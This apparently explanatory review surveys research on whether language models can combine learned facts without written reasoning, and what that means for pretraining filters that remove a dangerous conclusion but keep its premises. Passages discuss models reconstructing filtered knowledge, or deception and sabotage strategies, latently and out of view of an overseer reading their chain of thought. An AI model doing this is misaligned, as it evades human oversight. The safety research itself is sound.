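# Will language models get better at combining learned facts without writing out their reasoning?

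## What latent composition is and why a filter might depend on it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it learns facts in the process. Latent composition, also called latent or implicit multi-hop reasoning, is the combining of two or more of those facts inside the model without writing out any intermediate step. This matters for AI safety because one way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is to filter a dangerous conclusion out of its training text but leave in the harmless-looking facts from which it follows. The filter works only as long as the model does not combine those facts.

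### One question, answered two ways

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" Answering it requires looking up who performed the song (John Lennon) and then whom he married (Yoko Ono). Each lookup is a hop, and a question is a two-hop question when the second lookup starts from the result of the first. The song named in the question is the head entity, Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity, and Ono is the answer entity.

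These terms come from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), which also gives the structure in symbols. A relation r₁ (performer) leads from the head entity e₁ to the bridge e₂, a relation r₂ (spouse) leads from e₂ to the answer e₃, and the two-hop question asks for r₂(r₁(e₁)). The paper's own example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States.

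A model asked to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" can first write that the performer is John Lennon, then that his spouse is Yoko Ono. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called chain of thought, or CoT. Here it puts Lennon's name on the page before the model needs it for the second lookup. In the no-CoT condition, the model is told to answer directly, with no other text, so it has to begin with "Yoko Ono". Lennon's name never appears, and anything the model does with it happens internally.

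Models often answer correctly when they write out the steps but fail when they answer directly. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can give X's date of birth and name X as Y's closest friend, but cannot directly say when Y's closest friend was born. A correct direct answer does not prove that the model identified Lennon as an intermediate step, since it may have learned a shortcut from seeing the song and Ono mentioned together in training.

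### Where the facts are and when the model uses them

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the model runs the text so far through a stack of layers, from first to last, in what is called a forward pass. The new token then joins the text and the next pass begins. The number of layers is fixed, so Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, uses the same 32 layers for easy and hard questions. "Yoko Ono" may take several tokens, but the first of them already has to point to the right person, so the model must have done both lookups by the end of the pass that produces it.

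The layers' output depends on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The parameters also store the model's facts, but not in a table with a row for each person and a column for each relationship. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods for removing knowledge from models, describes facts as spread across the parameters and entangled with one another, so that changing one can disturb others. Balesni and his co-authors cite work that places a given fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. These accounts can both be true, because a fact may be concentrated in a few layers and still share its parameters with many others.

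Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large collection of text, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction error, or loss. The model acquires most of its factual knowledge in this stage. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on chosen examples, such as sample conversations or invented facts that an experimenter wants to plant. Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model writes out its reasoning on a problem, and the procedure reinforces attempts that end in the correct answer. This trains written reasoning, and it may or may not also change what happens in a single forward pass.

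### Two ratios, and what each leaves out

Suppose a test contains 1,000 two-hop questions. For each one, the testers first ask the two single-hop questions behind it, and the model gets both right in 600 cases. Here, "knowing" a fact means only that the model answers the single-hop question correctly. The testers then ask the two-hop questions with no chain of thought. Of the 600 questions for which the model knows both facts, it gets 60 right.

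Latent composability is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without CoT, out of those where it knows both facts. Here it is 60 out of 600, or 10%. The compositionality gap is the share of all two-hop questions that the model gets wrong even though it knows both facts. Here it is 540 out of 1,000, or 54%.

The two measures have different denominators, so one can change while the other stays the same. A second model that has learned more facts might know both parts of 900 questions and get 90 of those right. Its latent composability would still be 10%, but its compositionality gap would grow to 81% because it fails to combine more of the facts it knows, even though it is no worse at combining them than the first model.

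Papers also use the term "compositionality gap" loosely. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) traces it to work by Press and colleagues in 2022 and defines it as a "proportion of examples", which read literally means all examples. Dividing by the 600 instead gives 90%, which makes the gap 100% minus latent composability. *AgentCoMa* (2025), a benchmark of tasks that each need one commonsense step and one mathematical step, uses the term for how often a model gets both steps right separately minus how often it gets the combined task right. If the model in the example also guessed 20 correctly of the 400 questions whose parts it did not fully know, its overall two-hop accuracy would be 8%, and this gap would be 60 minus 8, or 52 percentage points. *AgentCoMa* also applies the term to reasoning models, so a compositionality gap is not always measured without CoT.

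To measure latent composability, Yang and colleagues exclude questions that the model might have answered by guessing, and answers in which it wrote down the bridge entity or listed several candidates despite the instructions. When they compare models, they use only questions whose individual facts all of those models know. Otherwise, a model that knows only the most famous facts would face an easier test than one that also knows obscure ones.

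Latent composability is the more informative ratio for a filter that leaves premises in the training data, because the developer has to assume that the model will learn them. But it is an average. If it is 10%, the model can't reach most conclusions of that sort without writing out its reasoning, but the developer still doesn't know whether it can reach the particular one they want to keep out.

### Filtering the conclusion and keeping the premises

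In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe the usual filtering procedure, which they tried at the AI company Anthropic. A classifier scores every document in the pretraining data for harmfulness, the developers remove those above some threshold, and they train a model from scratch on the rest. Raising or lowering the threshold trades safety against usefulness.

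*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues for filtering data before training because a safeguard added to a finished model leaves the unwanted capability in the underlying model. An attacker can then bring it back with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguard) or some fine-tuning. Filtering is also used outside research. According to OpenAI documentation quoted by Fortune (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for a model with downloadable parameters for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

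A filter can remove parts of a document instead of the whole. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filters individual tokens, and Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, filter sentences. They study how facts carry over from English to Persian, not dangerous knowledge, but one of their rules shows how a very narrow filter would work. To remove the fact that Einstein's field was physics, they list two Persian forms of his name and five of the word for physics, then delete every sentence that contains both a form of his name and a form of the word. Sentences that mention only one of the two stay. Doing this for 500 facts removed 0.61% of their Persian text.

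A conclusion-only filter removes explicit statements of an unwanted fact but leaves the facts from which it follows. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Connecting the Dots* that a developer might redact every instance of a hazardous fact and still leave implicit evidence of it, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. A model might then infer the fact without any written reasoning. In latent composition, as in two-hop questions, the evidence is two exact facts that share an entity. Their experiments use more diffuse evidence, such as thousands of distances between an unnamed city and known ones, from which a model could identify the city.

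Filtering only the conclusion is attractive because the premises tend to be ordinary knowledge. Chen and colleagues point out that general scientific information serves legitimate users as well as malicious ones, and a developer who removes it all will have a model that is worse at chemistry and biology. Removing only the conclusion does very little damage to the model's abilities, but it assumes that the model will not combine the premises left in the data to reach the conclusion.

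### Three filters that look alike

In the Lennon example, a developer might want a model not to know that the performer of "Imagine" was married to Yoko Ono. A conclusion-only filter would remove every passage that connects Ono with the song, but keep passages that name Lennon as the performer and passages about his marriage. The unwanted fact is no longer stated anywhere, but it still follows from the remaining data.

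The developer could also remove a premise, such as every passage that connects Lennon with "Imagine". In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model after training, and their logic also applies to a filter. In their example, an invented Camila Flores has a child, Wyatt Ross. A model that has lost this fact may still know that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Under their rule, which ignores stepchildren, those two facts imply the first. They call removing only the target fact superficial unlearning. For deep unlearning, let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts removed, and R a set of logical rules. The target is deeply unlearnt if it lies outside Ω(K \ U, R), the set of everything that follows from the remaining facts under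 the rules.

A conclusion-only filter leaves the unwanted fact inside Ω, so the fact still follows from what the model knows. The developer is betting that the model can't work it out in a forward pass.

Removing one premise closes that difference only if there is one route to the conclusion, and often there are more. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley from the Harry Potter novels, who can be inferred to be siblings either from having the same father or from having the same mother. Deleting the fact that Arthur is Ron's father leaves the route through Molly open. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the minimal set of facts whose removal breaks every supporting path they can find. If the search misses a path, the model keeps all of that path's premises, and the only protection is its failure to combine them, as with the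 conclusion-only filter.

The broadest option is to remove the whole subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology that could serve as a proxy for knowledge about bioweapons. Their stricter filter removes every document containing two or more blocklisted terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the Lennon example, this would mean deleting everything about Lennon, including the song and the marriage. Such a filter can still fail, for instance when a user pastes the missing material into the prompt, but getting better at combining facts helps a model little if it never learned them. The conclusion-only filter is the only one that depends entirely on the model failing to combine facts.

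Even that failure protects less than it seems to. A model that holds both premises may combine them in writing, and as Wu and colleagues note, someone who extracts the two premises can draw the conclusion without the model's help. The failure still protects against a user who does not know which premises to ask for and gets only a direct answer. It also helps when the concern is what the model itself might do. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage by AI systems. If a model could reconstruct such a strategy only by writing out the steps, an overseer reading its chain of thought would have a chance to notice, which the overseer would not have if the model could do it latently.

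### What might make models better at it

The simplest possibility is that size alone makes models better at combining facts. The training text may also matter, both in how often a fact appears and in whether the two facts ever appear in the same document. Compositional exposure, meaning text that uses a fact as a step in a longer inference instead of only stating it, may matter too. Another possible factor is how much computation a model can do before it answers. More layers would increase this, as would filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens such as dots placed between the question and the answer to give the model more positions to compute in. Looped models increase it by running the same layers more than once before producing a token. Finally, reasoning training might also improve the answers models give without written reasoning, or it might make models more dependent on writing out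 their reasoning.

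## How one forward pass joins two facts, and why the second step fails

Whether more layers, more text or repeated layers would help a model combine facts without writing out its reasoning depends on where the process fails inside the model. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes the model working out the bridge entity, which links the two facts, in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. In many failures, the model finds the bridge entity but doesn't use it.

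### The standard account, step by step

Given the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to continue with a name. The model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state or representation, which every layer updates in two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's representation separately. The model predicts the next word from the last layer's representation of the last token, "is".

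On the standard account, early layers look up the performer, so the representation at the token "Imagine" encodes John Lennon. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token. Later layers combine it with "spouse" and look up Yoko Ono.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for these steps in six models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and for each model removed the questions it could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" for any model that also answered Yoko Ono to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is".

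To test whether a representation encodes Lennon, the researchers used Patchscopes, a form of activation patching, which means copying a representation from one run of the model into another and observing how the output changes. In Patchscopes, the second run's prompt lists short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends in a placeholder, x. They put the representation from "Imagine" in place of x and counted Lennon as encoded if the model then wrote about John Lennon.

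The researchers could read the bridge entity at that position in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the two-hop question correctly. When LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the answer first appeared at the last token around layer 17. To check whether information passed from "Imagine" to the last token, they blocked attention between the two, seven layers at a time, and also looked for the bridge entity at the last token. They detected the transfer with at least one of these tests in 71% to 97% of cases, on average in or somewhat before the middle layers.

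This fits the standard account but doesn't rule out other routes to the answer. In LLaMA 3 8B, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at "Imagine" for only 46% of the questions that the model got right. For the rest, either Patchscopes missed the entity or the model reached the answer another way. The researchers treat their figures as lower bounds and expect that other routes exist.

### Finding the bridge entity too late

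Biran and colleagues also collected two-hop questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. They could still read the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of these failures, so the first step had often worked.

Their explanation relies on layers doing different jobs. If only early layers can look up Lennon's wife, and the representation of Lennon is ready only after those layers, the model can't use it for the lookup, because a forward pass can't return to earlier layers.

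They tested this with a technique they call back-patching. They recorded a representation at a later layer, then ran the same prompt again and inserted it into an earlier layer at the same token, so that the information went through some of the layers a second time. Depending on the model and the token, this produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong. The highest figure comes from Pythia 6.9B, and the largest model, LLaMA 3 70B, reached about 57%.

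Biran and colleagues counted a question as recovered in the 66% if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 ways to pair a later layer with an earlier one. Some of these recoveries may be luck, and nobody knows in advance which pair to use, so the researchers don't offer back-patching as a practical way to improve answers.

The timing evidence is also mixed. The bridge entity appeared later in the failures than in the successes in four of the six models, as it should if lateness were the whole problem, but it appeared slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. Back-patching helped Pythia 6.9B the most. In the LLaMA models, patching the last token worked better than patching "Imagine", which Biran and colleagues take as a hint that the later stages fail more often than the first lookup.

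Pan and colleagues report another explanation, from Yu and colleagues (2025). In some failures, the signal for the bridge entity in the upper layers is so strong that it outweighs the signal for the answer. Adding an attention mechanism that gave lower layers access to information from higher ones, a remedy similar to back-patching, raised accuracy substantially.

### A fact has to have served as a second step

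Nobody can say exactly which facts a pretrained model has seen combined. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on invented facts. These facts cover 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each a meaningless symbol. Every entity has 20 facts, for a total of 40,000.

The main model has 8 layers. Its training data contained all 40,000 facts as single statements, along with 273,600 two-hop questions and their answers. Zhang and colleagues built these questions from only 95% of the facts, so the other 2,000 appeared only as single statements.

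They then tested the model on four sets of unseen two-hop questions. Each set is named with two letters, one for each hop in order. I (in-distribution) means that the model had practised combining that hop's fact with others, and O (out-of-distribution) means that it had seen the fact only on its own. After long training, the model answered every II question correctly. It reached over 80% on OI, where only the second fact was practised, but stayed close to zero on IO and OO, even after 3.5 million training steps.

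So a model needs practice only with the second fact. In the Lennon example, it could use "John Lennon performed Imagine" as the first step even if it had seen that sentence only on its own. But it would still fail if it had never used Lennon's marriage as the second step of another question.

To see why, Zhang and colleagues first used the logit lens. After the last layer, a model converts the representation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, to see what the model would output if it stopped there. For token t after layer l, it gives a possible output x the probability

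p_l(x | t) = softmax(Eᵀ LayerNorm(h_l(t)))

Here h_l(t) is the representation, LayerNorm rescales it, Eᵀ compares it with the vector for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. By layer 5, the bridge entity had a high probability at the token for the first relation. The answer's probability started to rise only after layer 5, at the token for the second relation. The second lookup therefore had to happen in layers 6 to 8.

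They next checked whether the first hop was the weak point. In a two-hop question, they replaced the layer-5 representation of the bridge entity with one for the same entity taken from a different single fact. Early in training, this made the model answer incorrectly. Later it still answered correctly, first with replacements from practised facts and then with replacements from unpractised ones. Those two improvements coincided with the rise in accuracy on II and OI. By the end, the model represented an entity in much the same way whichever fact had led to it, so the upper layers could use the result of almost any first hop.

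The second step fails because training on single facts doesn't teach the upper layers to look those facts up. When the model learns that Lennon's spouse is Ono as a single fact, the lower layers do the lookup and produce a representation of Ono by layer 5. The upper layers only have to turn it into the output "Ono". In the two-hop question, the lower layers produce a representation of Lennon by layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up his spouse. They have learned to do that only for facts that served as the second step of a training question.

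Two experiments support this diagnosis. In the first, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the final layer's representation from an earlier one with a single matrix W (h_L ≈ W h_l). From layer 5 onward this worked almost perfectly for single facts, as we would expect if the upper layers only convert a finished result. It worked much less well for two-hop questions at layer 5. In the second experiment, they blocked attention in layers 6 to 8 from the second relation back to the token that holds the entity. Two-hop accuracy fell almost to zero, while accuracy on single facts hardly fell. The second experiment is more convincing because it changes the computation instead of only describing it.

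The diagnosis may also explain what Biran and colleagues saw. The later layers may be unable to look up the second fact because training on single statements never required them to.

### Two ways to repair the second step

Zhang and colleagues first tried training the upper layers on the 2,000 facts those layers had not practised. They collected the finished model's layer-5 representations of entities and relations and assembled the facts from these. They then fed the facts straight into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to give the right answers, without adding any new two-hop questions. Between rounds of this training, they repeated some ordinary training so that the model would not lose what it could already do. Accuracy on IO and OO rose substantially within 7,750 steps, but the method needs a separate training stage.

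The second remedy changes the model's design. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same parameters as the bottom four, so the model in effect runs one block of four layers twice. When this looped model learns Lennon's marriage as a single fact, it stores the fact in parameters that also run in the second pass, after the first hop has identified Lennon.

| Test set | First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
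|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | practised | practised | 100% | 100% |
| OI | only stated | practised | over 80% | 97% |
| IO | practised | only stated | almost 0% | 97% |
| OO | only stated | only stated | almost 0% | 84% |

The looped figures come from the paper's main results, but an appendix gives lower ones for the shared-parameter model, about 80% on OI and 60% on OO, so the size of the gain is less certain than the gain itself. A looped model built like Llama scored 83% on IO and 54% on OO. On facts from Wikidata, the two designs scored 74% to 79% on IO and 62% to 66% on OO. For that test, Zhang and colleagues selected an unusually well-connected part of the database and supplied 7.2 two-hop examples for every practised single fact. They cite a ratio of about 0.5 for one set of real-world questions, so the test is still far from ordinary text.

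According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026), Boshi Wang and colleagues had already found both the two-stage computation and the benefit of sharing layers, as looping does, in 2024. Zhang and colleagues add a more detailed account of why sharing helps.

They also tried to get the same effect without sharing, by feeding the ordinary input vectors for single facts directly into layer 5 during training. This brought IO to nearly 100%, as expected from the diagnosis, but OO reached only about 4%, and OI fell from over 80% to about 6%. Teaching the upper layers to look up facts is evidently not enough if it disturbs how the model represents the bridge entity. Balesni and his co-authors tried a related idea, forcing the two facts into separate layers during fine-tuning.

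### One entity, two representations

Looping works only if the vector for Lennon that comes out of the first pass resembles the one the model receives when his name is in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured this resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. They compared the bridge entity's vector at layer 5, when the model processes a two-hop question, with its vector at layer 1, when the model processes a single fact. The similarity was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model.

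Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) focus mainly on this mismatch in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They point out that training on single facts never requires a model to represent an entity the same way as an output and as an input. The model can learn "Imagine, performer: Lennon" and "Lennon, spouse: Ono" with two unrelated representations of Lennon.

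They tested this by patching. They took the representation from a small GPT-2 model that was about to output the bridge entity and put it where the entity's name would appear in the second fact. For unpractised facts, the model never produced the answer, whichever layer the representation came from. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a matching result for a simplified model. Without extra training examples to link the two representations, they stay nearly orthogonal, meaning they have almost nothing in common, and the model fails two-hop questions even though it has learned both facts.

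Lin and colleagues propose adding trivial training examples, called identity bridges, in which the model sees "Lennon" and has to output "Lennon". With these examples, small models otherwise trained only on single facts answered two-hop questions almost perfectly when there was only one kind of first hop. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of kinds rose to nine, and the same happened in models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma.

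Lin and colleagues don't consider this real two-step reasoning, because even a one-layer model can do it. Training pulls the representations together, so the model learns a direct association from the song to Ono. This differs from the usual shortcut, because no training example connected the two. The direct association is as bad as genuine composition for someone who wants to keep the conclusion out of a model.

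Venuto and Venuto also changed only the training data, but they kept the two-hop questions for practised facts. They repeated each individual fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which put its entity and relation in the positions that the second hop occupies in a two-hop question. In a standard 8-layer model with 200 entities and 20 relations, accuracy on unpractised combinations rose from near zero to perfect.

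The result depended on several conditions. When Venuto and Venuto gave only the unpractised facts in the new format, the model failed. They suggest that it needs the practised facts to connect the format to the skill it has already learned. When they removed the two-hop questions, the model failed on every kind of combination. Identity bridges did not help in that case, although the task was also harder than the one Lin and colleagues used. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, the improvement was only partial by the end of training. Venuto and Venuto expected longer training to complete it but lacked the computing resources to check.

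### Do hops line up with layers?

All of this assumes that a model resolves the hops in order, each in later layers than the one before. Liu, Liu and colleagues dispute that in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026). They used Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B with MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops. For four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, they could read the final answer at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but could read the first bridge entity, at the token for the entity named in the question, only from layer 5.6. This order would be impossible if the model had to find the bridge entity first.

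The evidence is weaker for two hops. On average, the first bridge entity became readable in Llama 3 at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1, as the standard account predicts. But the answer became readable first in 37% of the 258 two-hop questions where both entities were readable. That share was 46% for three hops and 70% for four.

There are reasons for caution. In GPT-J, the answer did not come before the first bridge entity on average for any number of hops. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, where the generated text may name a common entity by chance. Under one of their stricter filters, the four-hop difference in Llama 3 shrank to 0.1 layers (5.8 against 5.9). They also sorted questions only by which answers the model got right, without the shortcut check that Biran and colleagues used, so some of the early answers may be memorised associations.

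In place of an orderly chain, they propose that a model recalls and then extracts. Early layers bring up many related entities, each with some probability, and they do this at every token on the basis of the words so far. Attention in later layers then picks out the answer. The probability of the answer is a sum over possible paths:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(path | prompt) × P(answer | path, prompt)

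One path goes from "Imagine" through Lennon to Ono. Another goes directly from the wording of the whole question to Ono. On this view, the standard account describes only the most likely path.

To see which paths matter, Liu and colleagues disturbed the model at one place at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, it fell more when they disturbed the early layers at the last few tokens than at the subject of the question, especially when there were more hops. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less. GPT-J, the weaker model, apparently relied more on direct recall.

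Biran and colleagues think back-patching gives the bridge entity a second chance to reach the right layers, while Liu and colleagues think it strengthens an early recall of the answer that had been too weak. Both explanations fit the questions that back-patching recovers, so these results don't show which is right.

### What this implies for larger models

Data from Biran and colleagues give only limited support to the idea that the second hop fails because models run out of layers. If that were the reason, deeper models should do better. When LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared around layer 9 of 32, which left about 23 layers for the second hop. In the 70B model it appeared around layer 27 of 80, which left about 53. Yet back-patching still recovered 57% of the larger model's failures, compared with 39% to 47% of the smaller one's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because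 the larger model has more pairs of layers to try, but the extra depth did not remove the problem.

The diagnosis by Zhang and colleagues implies that size alone should do little, because a standard model with more layers still learns single facts without having to look them up in its upper layers. They did not test this directly. They varied depth only in looped models, where more layers helped. On their account, practice at using facts as a second step should matter. Larger models usually get more of this practice because they train on more text. For example, a passage about the wife of the man who wrote *In His Own Write*, one of Lennon's books, would train a model on the step from Lennon to Ono. A filter that removes text containing both "Imagine" and Ono would miss this passage because it doesn't mention the song.

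The mismatch between an entity as output and as input should be less of a problem in pretrained models than in small models trained only on symbols. Lin and colleagues note that ordinary text already teaches models to copy and restate names, which partly serves as an identity bridge. Failures in symbol-only models may therefore overstate the difficulty for models trained on web text.

Liu and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and GPT-J and Llama 3 differ in more than capability. Still, their account suggests that models will improve gradually and face no fixed barrier. On this account, a model fails when it recalls the later facts too weakly or doesn't pick out the answer from what it has recalled. A model that improves at both should answer more two-hop questions, including some whose second fact it was never trained to use as a second step. Liu and colleagues differ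 most from Zhang and colleagues on this last prediction.

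## Real-world facts: how composition changes with model size

If a standard model fails at two-hop questions because its upper layers never learned to look up the second fact, a larger model should do little better, but if it fails because it recalls the later facts too weakly, performance should improve steadily with size. Researchers have compared models of different sizes on real-world facts since at least 2022. The results up to 2024 led to the view that size barely helps, though newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

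### GPT-3 and LLaMA-2

In an early comparison in 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and separately on the single-hop questions behind them. According to *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), larger versions improved faster on the single-hop questions than on the two-hop ones, so the compositionality gap did not shrink, meaning that larger versions had learned more facts but were no better at combining them.

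Yang and colleagues wanted to know which hop caused the failures. They built TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types drawn from Wikidata, and used it to test Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

To test the first hop, the researchers used the logit lens to read how probable "Stevie Wonder" was at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". Then they changed the song to "Thriller", or changed the relation so the phrase read "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model had worked out who the singer was, the original wording should make Stevie Wonder more probable than the altered wording would. A model that could not do the first hop would pass half the time by chance. Changing the relation is the harder test, because a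 model might connect "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder without using the word "singer".

For the second hop, they nudged the model's representation h at that position in the direction that most increased the bridge entity's log probability, which they call EntRec:

ĥ(α) = h + α ∇EntRec(h)

They then checked whether a small nudge made the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured the likeness with

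CnstScore = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

Here p₂ and p₁ are the next-token probabilities for the two-hop and single-hop prompts, and H is cross-entropy, which grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. The second hop counted as successful if the score was increasing in α at α = 0, which would again happen half the time by chance.

| Test, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
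| First hop, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Only the first hop improved with model size. The number of prompt types on which a hop succeeded more than 80% of the time shows the same pattern. When the song or other head entity was changed, this number rose from 18 to 34 of the 52 types for the first hop but fell from 10 to 5 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain the result for GPT-3 and might point to a fundamental limit in the architecture or the pretraining of the time.

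That conclusion was stronger than the measurements allow. The second-hop test measures how often the nudge helped, not how much. If the larger model used the bridge entity more effectively each time but no more often, the test would show no change. It also doesn't measure whether the model gave the right answer. Yang and colleagues treat their results as a possible lower bound because they followed the effect of one layer at a time, and a model may use several routes at once.

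The averages also hide large differences between question types. For questions that go from a national anthem to its country and then to that country's president, the second hop succeeded in 82% to 89% of prompts at every model size, even at 7 billion parameters. The success rate was almost as high for questions about the founder of the university someone attended.

### Two shortcuts

Neither of these studies could rule out that a model had reached the right answer without using the bridge entity. For example, a model could answer the question about Scarlett Johansson and the Olympics correctly even if it had never learned when she was born. Johansson is an American actress, so many documents mention her and the United States together, and the model could answer from that association alone.

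The other shortcut is to ignore Johansson and give the most common answer to this type of question. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than any other country, so a model that guesses it for any question about a host will sometimes be right.

Both shortcuts inflate scores on tests that check only the final answer. They can also distort comparisons between model sizes. A larger model memorises more incidental associations from its training text, so it may improve on a two-hop test without getting better at combining facts.

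The first shortcut was available for most of the early questions. Sohee Yang, Nora Kassner and their colleagues checked the celebrity dataset from 2022 and found the head and answer entities together in one public corpus for 85% of the queries. GPT-3 plainly got many of these queries wrong. Because of this overlap, nobody can tell how many of its correct answers came from composition rather than association.

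Guessing appears to be the smaller problem in at least one newer test. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) replaced the head entity with one that leads to a different bridge. A model that used the head entity should then change its answer. The unmodified model kept its original answer on 7.9% of the questions.

A model's internals can also suggest that it skips the intermediate step. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters as it went from films to their directors' birth years. When the model answered correctly, they found no readable sign of the director before the year appeared. They did find clear signs of the intermediate step in other tasks, such as translating a word's antonym into Spanish. The model tended to skip the step when a single fixed shift in its vector space led from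 most inputs to their answers. The logit lens can miss a bridge entity, though, so the lack of a readable sign doesn't prove that the model skipped the step.

A conclusion-only filter can block only one of the two shortcuts. Deleting every passage that links the head entity to the answer removes that association from the training data, so a test score that depends on it overstates the risk that a model will reach the conclusion despite the filter. But a model may still guess the unwanted conclusion, without having seen either premise, if it is the most common answer of its kind.

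### SOCRATES

In November 2024, Yang, Kassner and colleagues published SOCRATES, a dataset built to block both shortcuts. It contains 7,232 cases, each with a two-hop question and the single-hop questions behind it. The researchers searched 4.8 billion training documents and excluded questions whose head and answer entities might have appeared together. They chose relations whose answers are hard to guess, and removed cases where a model could still guess or rely on a partial match between names. They tested 41 models on the dataset.

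This resembles the situation a conclusion-only filter is meant to create, because as far as the researchers could determine, no document mentions both the first and last entities. However, OpenAI has not published the training data of GPT-4o, its leading general model at the time, so a search of public documents can only approximate that data. Excluding pairs that appear together may also favour obscure or loosely connected entities, since famous people and large countries appear together somewhere in almost any big corpus. SOCRATES could therefore understate how well models combine prominent facts.

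GPT-4o had a latent composability of 7.6%. It answered 92.8% of the questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning, so it had the facts and could interpret the questions.

The type of bridge entity made an even larger difference than the choice of model. The best models scored above 80% when the bridge was a country but only about 6% when it was a year, as in the Johansson question. Models also formed an internal representation of the bridge entity more often in the kinds of question they answered well, which suggests that with years the process often fails at the first hop. A possible reason is that there are only about 200 countries and writers constantly use them to connect facts, whereas writers rarely identify a year by someone's birth and then ask what else happened that year.

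Larger models within a family generally did better, but the gains were small compared with the difference between countries and years. So size still seemed to help a little when researchers controlled for shortcuts, whereas the GPT-3 result was flat.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues also tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). Over the course of pretraining, the model became able to answer two-hop questions latently. All the checkpoints have the same number of parameters and layers, so size can't explain the improvement. The later checkpoints had learned from more text. This makes it hard to attribute differences between two finished models to size, because developers often train larger models on more text as well.

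### Llama 3 and OLMo 2

Newer model families allow comparisons over a wider range of sizes. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested versions of Llama 3 with 1 to 405 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 to 32 billion. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task and then a new input. For example, a model might see ten books, each paired with its author's birth year, and then have to give the year for another book.

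In cases where the model could do each step, the smallest version of Llama 3 failed at the combined task 72% of the time, and the largest failed 39% of the time. For OLMo 2, the failure rate fell from 74% in the smallest version to 49% in the largest.

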